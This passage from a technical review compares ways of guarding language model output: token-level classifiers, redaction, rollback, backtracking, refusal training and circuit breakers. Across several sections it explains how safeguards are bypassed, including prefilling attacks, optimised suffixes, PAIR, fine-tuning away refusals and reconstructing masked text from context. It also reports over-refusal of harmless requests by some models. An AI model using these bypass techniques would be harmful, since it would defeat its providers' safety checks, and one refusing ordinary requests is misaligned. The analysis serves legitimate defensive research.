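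Every rule that waits for evidence has to let harmful text accumulate first. Suppose harm begins at token o, the rule fires at token f, and the product holds back b scored tokens. The number of harmful tokens already on the screen is then

max(0, f − o − b)

If all of series B is harmful, the harm starts at token 1 (o = 1) and the rule fires at token 3 (f = 3). Without a buffer, the user sees two harmful tokens before the rule fires. A two-token buffer hides both and adds a delay of 40 milliseconds at 50 tokens a second. *HaloGuard 2.0* recommends a short buffer for operators who cannot tolerate any leak of the most severe material, but it doesn't specify a length.

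A longer buffer reduces exposure and provides more of the later text for judging each token, at the price of a longer delay:

| What the product waits for | Extra delay at 50 tokens a second | Series B tokens already shown | Later text available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the token's own score | None | 2 | None |
| Two more tokens | 40 ms | 0 | Two tokens |
| The end of a ten-token sentence | Up to about 0.2 s, plus the check | 0, if the check catches it | The rest of the sentence |
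| The end of a 160-token answer | Up to about 3.2 s, plus the check | 0, if the check catches it | The rest of the answer |

If a guard detects harmful text 40 tokens after it begins, the buffer must hold 40 tokens to keep that text from the user, and no buffer helps if the guard never detects it.

A slow guard adds its own delay. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports 0.37 milliseconds per token when one processor checks 64 answers at once, but this figure is the time for one step divided by 64. Each answer waits for the full step, which takes 23.7 milliseconds. At one token per step, the guard can check about 42 tokens a second in each answer, so it would fall behind a model that writes 50. The measurements left out a common optimisation that the developers expect to shorten the step substantially when the guard checks a single answer.

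### Why smoothing blurs a redaction

If smoothing makes a system stop an answer a few tokens late, a buffer can make up for the delay. How long the average stays high after the stop doesn't matter. Redaction, however, also depends on when the average falls.

If a perfect classifier scores the ten tokens of the dangerous sentence in the ibuprofen answer 1 and all other tokens 0, a 16-token average exceeds 0.6 only when the window contains all ten, since nine would give 9/16, or about 0.56. The average first exceeds 0.6 at the tenth dangerous token and stays above it for six more tokens. A system that redacted wherever the average exceeded 0.6 would therefore show the first nine dangerous tokens and hide the tenth along with six harmless ones, "Taking the tablet with food can", even though every individual score was correct.

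Latching a verdict does even more damage because it hides everything that follows. *Kelp* lists masking as a possible response to a flag, but its training discourages the score from falling, so a mask based on that score would tend to continue to the end of the answer.

A designer could centre the window on the token instead. With two tokens on either side and a threshold of 0.5, the average marks all ten harmful tokens and no others. At the first harmful token, three of the five tokens in the window are harmful, while at the token before it only two are. This delays each decision by two tokens. The window would also miss any harmful passage of only one or two tokens, so in the sentence about the locker, both "17" and "42" would stay on the screen.

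A smoothed score can still help if the system uses it only to decide whether to redact, and uses the unsmoothed scores to decide which words to hide. When the average passes its threshold, the system can go back through the buffer and hide each token whose own score is high. In the ibuprofen example, a nine-token buffer would be enough to hide the whole dangerous sentence and leave the advice about food visible. The system would still miss the locker combination, because two isolated high scores would never raise a 16-token average to 0.6.

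## What should happen to the answer once harm is detected?

When a classifier flags an answer, *HaloGuard 2.0* lets the application choose whether to stop the answer, replace the rest with safe text, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer. Other systems make the model rewrite the harmful part or choose different words before it appears. Redaction removes only the harmful part, but the remaining text can still reveal the redacted content.

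For the ibuprofen answer, the main options would work out like this if nothing went wrong:

| Action | What the user receives | What the model continues from |
|---|---|---|
| Redact | Three sentences and a mask | The original text, or the text with the mask |
| Stop | Two sentences and a notice | Nothing, since it stops writing |
| Replace the remainder | Two sentences and a safe text | Nothing, if the developer wrote the safe text in advance |
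| Roll back and rewrite | The earlier text, then a new continuation | The text before the rollback point |
| Start again | A new answer | The question, and in some systems the failed draft |
| Choose safer tokens | An answer with a different third sentence | The text that the user sees |
| Use another model | The other model's answer | The question |

### Stopping, replacing or using another model

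If the system stops the answer, the user doesn't get the advice about food, but the model can't add anything else that is dangerous. A replacement text can include something useful, such as a suggestion to ask a pharmacist, but a text written in advance can't continue the explanation it interrupts. Sending the finished answer to a reviewer doesn't protect anyone from the dangerous sentence. Review makes sense mainly for milder material, or for finding users who repeatedly ask for harmful content.

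Anthropic's fallback to a less capable model, described earlier, helps if the danger depends on expertise that the second model lacks. If both models can state the dangerous fact about ibuprofen, the second one needs its own safeguards.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all described classifiers that read hidden states. In the accounts discussed earlier, none of them describes using these classifiers to hide only the harmful words.

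### Going back and writing again

A system can also delete the harmful text and have the model try again. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) holds the newest 40 tokens in a buffer before showing them, and a guard model checks the text after every 20 tokens. If the guard model flags the answer, the system empties the buffer, rewinds the model's internal record of the text by 40 tokens and generates replacements, up to five times.

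The dangerous sentence about ibuprofen is ten tokens long, so a 40-token rollback would also delete most of the two sentences before it. The user wouldn't see the deletion, because those words would still be in the buffer. As with any buffer, if the guard reacted more than 40 tokens late, the start of the harmful text would already be on the screen.

Retrying alone only slightly reduced harmful answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered prompts from BeaverTails, and a separate classifier judged 12.28% of its unprotected answers harmful. Rollback with plain resampling lowered this to 10.06%. Each retry starts from the same question and much the same text, so the model probably tends to produce similar harmful text again.

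The results improved when the model first had to criticize its own answer, beginning with a set phrase of apology:

| After the rollback | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.3 | 66.2 |
| Apology only | 6.09% | 55.2 | 54.2 |
| Instruction to reflect only | 5.79% | 54.7 | 58.3 |
| Both | 4.53% | 56.0 | 57.1 |

Quality is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the answer to its own. The wait is 40 tokens at the start plus 40 for each rollback, so an average wait of 57.1 tokens means about 0.43 rollbacks per answer. At 50 tokens a second, the average wait is about 1.1 seconds, not counting the guard's own computing time.

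Adding retries reduced harmful answers only to about 4.5%. Lengthening the buffer reduced them to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens, or 2.4 seconds at the same speed. A longer rollback more often returns the model to a point before the answer started to go wrong, which may explain the difference.

Hu and colleagues describe the whole process as invisible to the user, but the model's self-criticism fills the new buffer, which the system then shows. Someone asking about ibuprofen could therefore find an apology in the middle of the explanation.

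The model can also learn to restart an unsafe answer without a separate guard. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B to write a special reset token after an unsafe beginning and then start a new answer, in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. They made the training examples by cutting harmful answers off at a point where a safety classifier already judged the text unsafe, then adding the reset token and a safe answer. The training rewarded the model for the reset and the safe answer but not for the unsafe beginning.

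These examples alone hardly changed the models' behavior. Llama reset in only 0.2% of its answers to harmful prompts. The researchers then trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, some of which penalized needless resets, and Llama's rate rose to 49.9%. Unsafe answers to the 1,033 test prompts fell from 5.3% to 1.5%, or from about 55 to about 15. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 6.1%, but its results table has 5.3%.)

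Half of the answers contained a reset, but only 5.3% were unsafe when the models couldn't reset, so many of the resets must have followed harmless beginnings. A needless reset delays the answer but doesn't deprive the user of a good one, provided the second attempt is just as good. On these prompts, resets delayed the first useful token by an average of one second and reduced the output of useful tokens by about 12%. The models almost never reset in tests unrelated to safety.

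A provider can make resets rarer by adding a negative number, called a logit bias, to the reset token's logit. A bias of −5 divides the odds of a reset at that step by about 148, so a probability of 50% becomes 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues found that a bias of −5 removed most of the delay with little loss of safety, but a bias of −20 roughly doubled the share of unsafe answers.

Their method deletes the text before the reset only after the whole answer is complete. Because a reset could still come while an answer is being generated, a product that streams its answers must either hold the text back or, if a reset comes, remove words the user has already begun to read.

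Starting again is also wasteful when one bad phrase follows pages of good text, as *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues. Its method, BSAFE, can go back to any point and write a safe replacement from there. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes a similar method in which the model writes one token that names the kind of violation and another that sets how far the software goes back. In the ibuprofen answer, the model could go back ten tokens, delete only the dangerous sentence and continue with the advice about food.

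If the model backtracked and replaced the harmful text itself, the user would see a smooth answer with no mask or other sign that anything was missing. Backtracking depends on the model recognizing its own mistake, though, and training it to do this can make ordinary answers worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* reports that a model trained on data produced with the BSAFE method scored 28.2% on a benchmark of chatbot conversations, well below a model with standard training.

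### Choosing a different word

*Root Defence Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2024) checks each token before adding it to the answer, so it doesn't have to go back. At every step, the system takes the most likely candidates for the next token. A small extra network predicts the hidden state that each candidate would produce, and a linear classifier scores those states. The system then chooses among the candidates by that score instead of by probability.

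The researchers trained the classifier on only 200 questions, half of them harmful, and then examined how it scored answers. When the question was harmful, the words of a refusal tended to score as *more* harmful than those of a compliant answer. So their formula picks the highest-scoring candidate, although they describe the method as preferring less harmful tokens. The classifier therefore seems to push the model towards refusing more than it pushes it away from particular dangerous words.

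It works well by that standard. Vicuna-7B, the least protected model in the tests, complied with 42.3% of harmful questions on its own and 5.3% with the system. Its refusals of harmless questions fell from 2% to zero. Llama 2 stopped complying with harmful questions altogether, but it refused 32.5% of harmless ones both with and without the system. Zeng and colleagues point out that their method can choose only from the model's own most likely tokens. The user therefore still gets a refusal when all of those tokens begin one, and the system can't produce a safe answer unless at least one of them leads to it.

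The system generated 73 tokens a second on Vicuna-7B, compared with 42 for the unprotected model. The gain comes from the extra network, which replaces much of the full model's work. Without that network, the classifier slowed generation to 21 tokens a second.

Replacing a rejected token with the model's next candidate can produce odd sentences. In one example, the answer to a question about car theft begins "The best way of stealing a car is not advisable". More seriously, the replacement could make a statement false. If the model is about to give a locker combination as 17 and the system substitutes "18", the combination stays secret, but the user gets a wrong number with no sign that it is wrong. In an answer about a medicine, a wrong number could be dangerous. A mask would at least show the user that something is missing.

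Systems that read hidden states can also limit such changes to the part of the answer that needs them. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, describes probes for 29 open models. The probes estimate at every token whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is unsafe and whether it contains made-up claims. The researchers use these scores to constrain what the model writes next. A medical version intervenes only where the scores indicate a risk, so it could in principle leave the first two sentences about ibuprofen unchanged. According to the report, the probes account for less than 0.5% of the total cost of serving the model.

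### A warning token from the model

The model can mark its answer as harmful instead of changing it. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to produce a "red flag" token during harmful answers. The provider's software can look for this token, remove it from the text and decide what to do with the answer.

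The training has three aims:

- make the red flag likely in the early part of a harmful answer
- keep the model's later predictions close to those of the original model once the flag has appeared
- keep its predictions on harmless conversations close to the original ones

Because of the second aim, the model keeps writing much the same harmful text after the flag, so the flag protects people only if the provider acts on it.

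In the tests, the software flagged an answer if the token's probability at any step exceeded 0.1% in two of the models or 1% in the third, even if the model never wrote the token. A language model computes a token's logit as a weighted sum of the last layer's hidden state, so watching this probability is much like running a linear probe on that layer. Unlike training a probe, though, this training also changed the model's weights, and therefore its hidden states.

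The researchers tried two realistic attacks on 159 harmful prompts, either inserting the first words of a compliant answer or sampling up to 16 answers. The models almost always refused or raised the flag. That is enough to stop an answer, but the flag's position is a poor guide to where the harm is. In each training example, the researchers chose a random point, usually near the start of the answer, and rewarded the flag at nearly every position up to that point, without trying to match the first harmful word. A version that always placed its flag at the very start did about equally well on the realistic attacks.

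For redaction, a model would need to produce one token at the start of a harmful passage and another at the end. Developers could train it to do this with the kind of span labels that HiddenGuard's router uses. The software could then hide the text between the two tokens without a separate classifier, but the protection would again depend on the model behaving as trained.

### Words that the model can read and the user can't

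Mei and colleagues mask only the user's copy of the answer, so the model continues from the original words. Because the model's copy has no gaps, the rest of the answer stays grammatical and coherent. But the model may also repeat the hidden words later, since nothing in its copy marks them as hidden.

Suppose that the locker's combination is 17 and then 42, and the model writes a second sentence after the one that gives it. The user might see this:

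> Turn the dial to ██ and then to ██. The second number is 25 more than the first, and together they make 59.

The second sentence contains neither 17 nor 42, but anyone can work out both from it. The model could write it only because the two numbers were still in its context. The router should be able to detect this kind of restatement, because the hidden state at "59" can draw on the original numbers. But it would need training examples in which harmless-looking words repeat hidden information in another form.

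Putting the mask in the model's context would remove this source of leaks but create other problems. Since the router can score a token only after the model has processed it, the software would have to delete that token from the model's record and process a mask in its place, which takes extra computation. The model would then continue from "Turn the dial to ██". If the combination appears elsewhere in the conversation, the model may well write "17" next, because the sentence needs a number. It might also start writing masks itself, or its explanation might become incoherent. Training on text with masks could make these problems less likely, but HiddenGuard leaves the model's weights unchanged.

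Methods that rewrite an answer differ in how they handle the harmful text. Zhang and colleagues leave the failed draft in the context because it may help the model write a safer second answer. Hu and colleagues remove it from the text the model continues, but show it to the model again when they ask for self-criticism. Both methods ask the model to change its answer, whereas redaction lets it continue generating without such a request.

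A chat product normally gives the model the earlier conversation along with each new message, so it must also choose which version of a redacted answer to include. HiddenGuard's pseudocode ends with both the original and a masked version. Suppose the masked text is a lock combination. If the product includes the original, the user can ask, "Is the second number higher than 40?", and the model can answer "Yes" without repeating anything that was masked. The classifiers must then recognize that this otherwise harmless word reveals information about the combination. If the product includes the masked version, the model can't look up the number in its earlier answer, but it can still find it if the combination came from a document the user uploaded or from the model's training.

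With many programming interfaces, the customer's software stores the conversation and sends it back with each request. Including the original words in that record would reveal them to the customer, so the provider must either keep a private copy or have the model continue from the masked text. If it keeps a private copy, anyone who gains access to that copy can read the harmful text. The provider must also apply the masks on its own servers, because if the user's browser applied them, the user could find the original words in the data sent to the browser.

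### What a mask gives away

Even a mask that hides every harmful token can reveal something through its length, its position and the text around it. Suppose that each of the locker's two numbers can be anything from 0 to 59. That makes 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible combinations. Suppose also that the system prints one marker for every digit and the reader sees two markers for each number:

| What the reader can see | Combinations left |
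|---|---|
| That the combination has two numbers | 3,600 |
| That each number has two digits | 2,500 |
| Also that the second is 25 more than the first | 25 |
| Also that together they make 59 | 1 |

In every row, the system has hidden all the digits of the combination. A test that counts only those tokens would give it a perfect score in every row, even the last, where the reader knows the combination.

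The length of the mask is the easiest of these clues to remove. The system can print a single marker of fixed length for the whole passage, though the user then can't tell whether it hides one word or a paragraph. The clues in the surrounding sentences are harder to remove. The system could hide more of the text or stop the answer after the first mask, but both would lose some of the harmless text that redaction is meant to keep. It could also use a second classifier to check whether a reader could still work out the hidden part from the finished, masked text, but this would delay the answer.

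Repeated requests make leaks more likely. If the system misses the combination in 5% of answers, independently each time, the chance that at least one of 20 answers shows it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

HiddenGuard always picks the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer, and a user would have to reword the question to get a different answer. The user could then combine the answers. For example, if one answer hides 17 but shows 42, and another hides 42 but shows 17, the user can work out the whole combination from the two.

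The position of a mask can confirm a guess about the hidden text. If a user asked the model to list all the numbers from 0 to 59 and the system hid only 17 and 42, the user would learn both numbers, but not their order. This would happen even though the router had scored every token correctly. Refusing the request or stopping the answer can also give hints, but a mask shows exactly which words matter.

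### Measuring what a reader can recover

*CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025) studies language models trained on reports about cyberattacks, which contain private details such as email addresses and the numbers that identify computers on a network. In its system, a second language model refuses prompts that seek these details and redacts any that still appear in an answer.

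To measure leakage, they count complete items instead of tokens. For each category c, such as email addresses, the leakage is

L(c) = (sensitive items that an attacker recovers / sensitive items in the training data) × 100%

If the training data contained 200 email addresses and an attacker obtained 26 of them, the leakage would be 13%. In the researchers' attack on one unprotected model, leakage was 13.6% for email addresses and 19.2% for port numbers, which identify services on a computer.

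This measure would correct one fault in HiddenGuard's pass@90% score. An answer that hides 18 of 20 words but shows both numbers of the locker's combination counts as a success under pass@90%. Under this measure, it would count as a leaked combination, and an answer that hides only the two numbers would count as fully protected.

But Batan Arachchige and colleagues count only exact matches, so they would not count the sentence about numbers that "make 59" as a leak. Their measure can also count a lucky guess as a leak. The port number 80 is very common in their data, so an attacker who gets a model to produce it may have learned nothing private.

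To deal with both problems, testers could give the masked answer to people or another language model, ask them to guess the hidden part, and compare their success with that of guessers who hadn't seen the answer. Someone who knows only that the locker takes two numbers has a 1 in 3,600 chance of guessing the combination. Reading that the second number is 25 more than the first, and seeing two markers in place of each, raises the chance to 1 in 25, which is 144 times higher. A system could lower this ratio by hiding more of the answer, so testers would also have to report how much harmless text it hid.

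## How does redaction differ from refusal training?

Refusal training changes what a language model writes, whereas redaction changes only what the user sees. If refusal training works perfectly on the ibuprofen question, the model never writes the dangerous sentence. With redaction, the model may well write it, and the classifiers have to hide it.

### What refusal training optimises

Mei and colleagues describe refusal training as a search for the weights that minimise

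average loss on harmless data + λ × average loss on adversarial data

The first loss is high if the model answers harmless requests badly. The second is high if it gives harmful answers to prompts written to obtain them. The positive number λ sets how much the second loss counts.

A toy model with a single weight, w, shows the effect of λ. If the harmless loss is w² and the adversarial loss is (1 − w)², the total is lowest at w = λ/(1 + λ):

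| λ | Best w | Harmless loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

In this example, one weight has to serve both purposes, so any gain in safety makes the harmless answers worse. A real model has billions of weights and can learn to treat two requests differently, so it may become safer without making its harmless answers much worse.

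The simplest way to reduce the adversarial loss is to show the model examples. Developers pair a harmful request q with a refusal r and adjust the weights to reduce

−Σᵢ ln P(rᵢ | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

This loss is low when the model gives each token of the refusal a high probability. Developers usually add a second stage that rewards the answers that people or other models rate more highly.

Redaction leaves the weights alone, which explains most of the practical differences:

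| | Refusal training | Redaction |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The model's weights | The displayed text |
| When it decides | Mostly as the answer begins | At every token |
| How developers change the policy | They retrain and retest the model | They retrain the classifiers or move a threshold |
| If someone copies the model | The copy keeps the training | The copy can run without the classifiers |
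| Mistakes on harmful requests | The model writes harmful text | Some harmful words stay visible |
| Mistakes on harmless requests | The model declines or leaves out useful content | Useful words disappear |

Updating the language model may also force developers to retrain the classifiers, since new weights produce new hidden states.

Because HiddenGuard doesn't change the model's weights, it can't fix over-refusal, the problem that Mei and colleagues start from. If the model declines to help with the "killer slideshow", there is no answer to redact. To reduce over-refusal, a developer would have to start with a model that refuses less and rely on the classifiers to hide any harmful text it writes.

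That would make the system somewhat less safe. Suppose the classifiers miss 13% of harmful answers. If the model writes harmful answers to 12% of harmful requests and refuses the rest, users see harmful text after about 1.6% of harmful requests. That rises to 7.8% if the model writes harmful answers to 60% of them.

### Refusals often depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families on 330 harmful instructions. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

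The researchers then took the base versions of the models, which had no safety training, and started each answer with a refusal phrase. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions on its own, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who begin by declining rarely go on to help, and base models have learned this pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to begin with a refusal.

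To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues gave the chat and base versions the same harmful answers and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to each next token. They measured the difference with the KL divergence:

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

For each token in the vocabulary, p is the chat version's probability and q is the base version's. D would be zero if training changed nothing, and about 1.76 if there were only two possible tokens and training changed their probabilities from 10% and 90% to 90% and 10%. In both model families, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

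The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. If refusal training lowers the first probability from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9, the product falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, so the model does well in ordinary tests. But an attacker who can supply the first token still gets the rest with a probability of 0.9.

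A prefilling attack supplies the start of the model's answer. The chat version of Llama 2 continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers, and in 2024 Anthropic's API for Claude also let customers do this.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why refusal training so rarely affects later tokens. People who write example refusals don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing. And during training based on ratings, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces harmful text that could be penalized.

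The shortcut is also easy to undo. Fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and changed the first few tokens of its answers most. With a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens, the rate after a full fine-tuning attack was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. But a developer can impose this penalty only when customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers.

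Unlike refusal training, a redaction classifier doesn't depend on the answer's opening words, because it keeps scoring tokens after the answer has begun. It may also keep working after some fine-tuning, since Zhao and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests still represented those requests as harmful.

### Training a model to refuse partway through

Developers can also train a model to refuse later in the answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on answers that begin harmfully and then suddenly turn into refusals, even in the middle of a sentence. Half the time, the example was an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it began with between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The training minimised

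0.2 × (loss on the refusal, given the harmful beginning) + 0.8 × (loss on harmless answers)

The harmless answers came from the original model, so the second part discouraged the model from changing them. With only 256 harmful examples, this training made several attacks much less successful:

| Attack | Original model | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
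| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimised, meaningless suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying how the software picks tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Retraining Llama 2 only slightly reduced how often a judge preferred it to an older OpenAI model, from 51.8% of cases to 49.5%.

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) describes a more thorough method called Decoupled Refusal Training, or DeRTa. The researchers first looked at where refusals occur. Across 800 attack prompts, Llama 3 8B Instruct produced refusal words in 480 answers, and in 478 of them the words came within the first five tokens. DeRTa's loss for a harmful request q, a refusal r and a harmful answer h is

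−ln P(r | q, first k tokens of h) − Σₜ ln P("sorry" | q, first t − 1 tokens of h)

The first term resembles the training that Qi and colleagues used, with k chosen at random. The second rewards the model for starting a refusal at every position in the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer trains it to do so at 200 positions. Neither term rewards the model for writing the harmful tokens.

On Llama 3 70B, the average success rate of six attacks was 70.6% after standard safety training and 8.8% after DeRTa. The average score on three tests of usefulness hardly changed (81.9 against 81.4). One attack removes the formatting that marks a request, so that the model treats the request as text to complete. It succeeded 4.0% of the time against DeRTa and 25.0% against the method of Qi and colleagues. An attack that disguises requests as computer code still succeeded 21.5% of the time against DeRTa.

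The researchers also applied DeRTa to Llama 3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse. The attack success rate fell from 34.9% to 2.2%, but the average of the three usefulness scores also fell, from 89.3 to 87.0. That drop is small, but it doesn't quite fit the researchers' claim that the method leaves helpfulness intact.

More recent training methods also affect later tokens in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged method with DPO, a common way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe answers, the average measured suppression was 9.0 for the staged method and 3.3 for DPO. The staged method also improved resistance to prefilling.

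Late in an answer, a model's hidden states may indicate harm even though the model continues generating the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes experiments that interrupted answers by inserting the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The hidden states at these tokens separated harmful from harmless answers much more clearly than those at the last generated token, and the separation became clearer as the answers grew longer.

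That result poses a difficulty for redaction, because HiddenGuard's classifiers read the hidden states of ordinary text. Inserted tokens might help an activator classify the text so far, though they would take some extra processing. They would be less useful to a router, which has to classify each word separately.

Qi and colleagues and the DeRTa researchers both trained models on harmful requests, not on innocent questions that lead to one dangerous sentence. Even if the training worked for the ibuprofen question, the model would stop after two sentences and apologize, so the user wouldn't get the advice about food.

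### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, the source of two of HiddenGuard's losses, also act after the answer has begun. When the model starts to write harmful text, its hidden states are disrupted, which turns the answer into a refusal or nonsense.

For models that already refuse well, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* removes the harmful requests from the training examples and keeps only the harmful answers. This bypasses the model's existing refusals, so the training can act on the harmful text itself. It should also make it harder for the model to learn a shortcut based on the prompt.

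On Llama 3 8B Instruct, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, one of which used no attack. The success rate of prefilling fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The score on MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) nevertheless reports a 100% success rate from attacking the vectors that represent the input, which requires direct access to the model.

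Mei and colleagues object that such methods constrain hidden states too broadly. They warn of "representation collapse", in which different harmful inputs get nearly the same hidden state, and of side effects on harmless inputs. Collapse among harmful inputs does little damage if the aim is to stop the model from answering them. Side effects on harmless inputs would matter more, but the MT-Bench scores suggest they were small.

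### HiddenGuard's theoretical case

Mei and colleagues argue for redaction using a theorem about the refusal objective. The theorem is that optimising a model for safety makes its answer to at least one harmless input less useful. This is almost certainly true but doesn't show much, since a change to billions of weights is bound to make some answers worse and may make others better.

The proof also assumes most of its conclusion. It supposes that for some harmless input the two losses pull the weights in opposite directions, as they do in the toy model. It then sets the combined slope to zero for that input alone, although at the minimum only the average slope over all inputs has to be zero. Even a correct slope at the trained weights wouldn't show whether the loss had been lower before training.

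Like refusal training, redaction can spoil harmless answers. An answer becomes less useful whenever the classifiers hide a harmless word. To choose between the two methods, a developer needs to know how often each one spoils a harmless answer, and how badly.

According to a second theorem, HiddenGuard's output keeps at least as much information about harmless tokens as a refusal-trained model's output, apart from a negligible amount. The proof assumes that redaction never affects harmless tokens, which rules out false positives. It also relies on the principle that processing an output can't add information about the original text. Applied here, that principle would mean that HiddenGuard's output contains no more information than the refusal-trained model's, but the theorem needs it to contain at least as much.

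Experiments suggest that how much performance a model loses in refusal training depends heavily on how developers carry out the training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) covers models trained to decline both harmful requests and questions they lack the knowledge to answer. When the safety training came first, the models refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost a substantial amount of general ability and factual accuracy. The researchers therefore compared different training orders and chose the one that best preserved performance. By contrast, the losses under DeRTa were small.

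Mei and colleagues also argue that scoring tokens one at a time can never capture the meaning of a sentence, whichever vectors the classifier reads, and that no function of the token scores can equal the probability that the sentence is harmful.

The argument works for vectors that ignore context. A classifier that reads such vectors might score "kill" 0.6, "the" 0, and both "process" and "neighbour" 0.1. "Kill the process" and "kill the neighbour" would then have identical scores, so no function of those scores could tell them apart.

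The argument for adding an activator doesn't work for hidden states, because they already reflect the earlier words. A classifier can score "neighbour" 0.9 and "process" 0.1, and g can return the last score.

### HiddenGuard against attacks

Mei and colleagues tested HiddenGuard on 200 harmful tasks from HarmBench, a standard collection, choosing those on which attacks succeed most often. They compared each model with and without HiddenGuard, using plain requests and four attacks. GCG and PEZ add an optimised suffix to the request. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the prompt until it works, and TAP-Transfer uses prompts that worked on other models.

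These are the success rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct, next to those from the circuit-breaker experiments on the same model:

| Attack | Without HiddenGuard | With HiddenGuard | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 13.4% | 1.1% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 40.0% | 0.9% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PEZ | 36.2% | 2.0% | not reported | not reported |
| TAP-Transfer | 11.6% | 1.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
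| PAIR | 38.5% | 6.8% | 18.7% | 7.5% |

HiddenGuard lowers the success rates from 11.6–40.0% to 0.9–6.8%. The models had already had refusal training, so the test compares refusal alone with refusal plus redaction. It suggests that HiddenGuard can catch much of what refusal misses, but doesn't show that redaction could replace refusal.

Circuit breakers reached similar rates. The two sets of results come from different selections of tasks, and PAIR succeeded about twice as often on the unprotected model in HiddenGuard's tests, so the table can't show which method is better. Mei and colleagues did not test circuit breakers alongside HiddenGuard, though that would have been the most informative comparison.

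They also do not say whether the evaluator read the masked or the original version of partly redacted answers, or how much harmful text had to remain for an attack to count as successful. An evaluator that looked for complete instructions might count an answer with a few masked words as a successful defence, even if a reader could easily fill the gaps. Stopping the answer when the activator triggers might have produced equally low attack success rates, so the results don't show that choosing individual words to redact has any benefit.

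Most of the percentages are not multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with one attempt at each of 200 tasks. They may be averages over several attempts, but the HiddenGuard paper doesn't explain this.

With HiddenGuard on Mistral 7B, plain requests succeeded 15.2% of the time, more often than any of the four attacks (2.1% to 6.4%). Perhaps the unusual wording of the attack prompts made them easier for the activator to recognise. If so, the attacks' low success rates depend partly on attackers using prompts that look like attacks. None of the four attacks was designed to deceive HiddenGuard's classifiers, but an attacker who knew about the classifiers could try to deceive them.

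### A small loss that needs explaining

HiddenGuard slightly lowered scores on general tests. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects, Llama 3 fell from 41.0 to 39.6, Mistral from 30.9 to 30.2 and Llama 2 from 19.2 to 19.0. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.1 or 0.2 points. Mei and colleagues describe the redaction as "without loss in capability" in the abstract of the 2026 paper.

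The losses are small, but HiddenGuard is supposed to leave the language model unchanged, so any loss should come from hiding harmless text. On MMLU-Pro, redaction would have to spoil about 3.4% of the answers that Llama 3 would otherwise have got right (1.4 points out of 41.0). An activator with an accuracy of 99.99% shouldn't trigger nearly that often. It may trigger more on exam questions about chemistry or medicine because they resemble harmful text more than the harmless conversations in the activator's test data do. Another possibility is that the low-rank update did change the language model, as the training pseudocode implies.

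### Rewarding safe partial help

Mei and colleagues compare redaction with models that either answer or refuse. Developers can also train a model to answer as fully as is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5.

Two prompts about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance illustrate the problem. Both ask for the same technical details, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second, although the information would be equally dangerous in either case. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the first prompt and instead offered general safety guidance and a circuit template without numbers.

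In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples to choose among a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, it receives a reward for each answer:

reward = h × s

Here h is the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative. With invented scores, the ibuprofen question might give these rewards:

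| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
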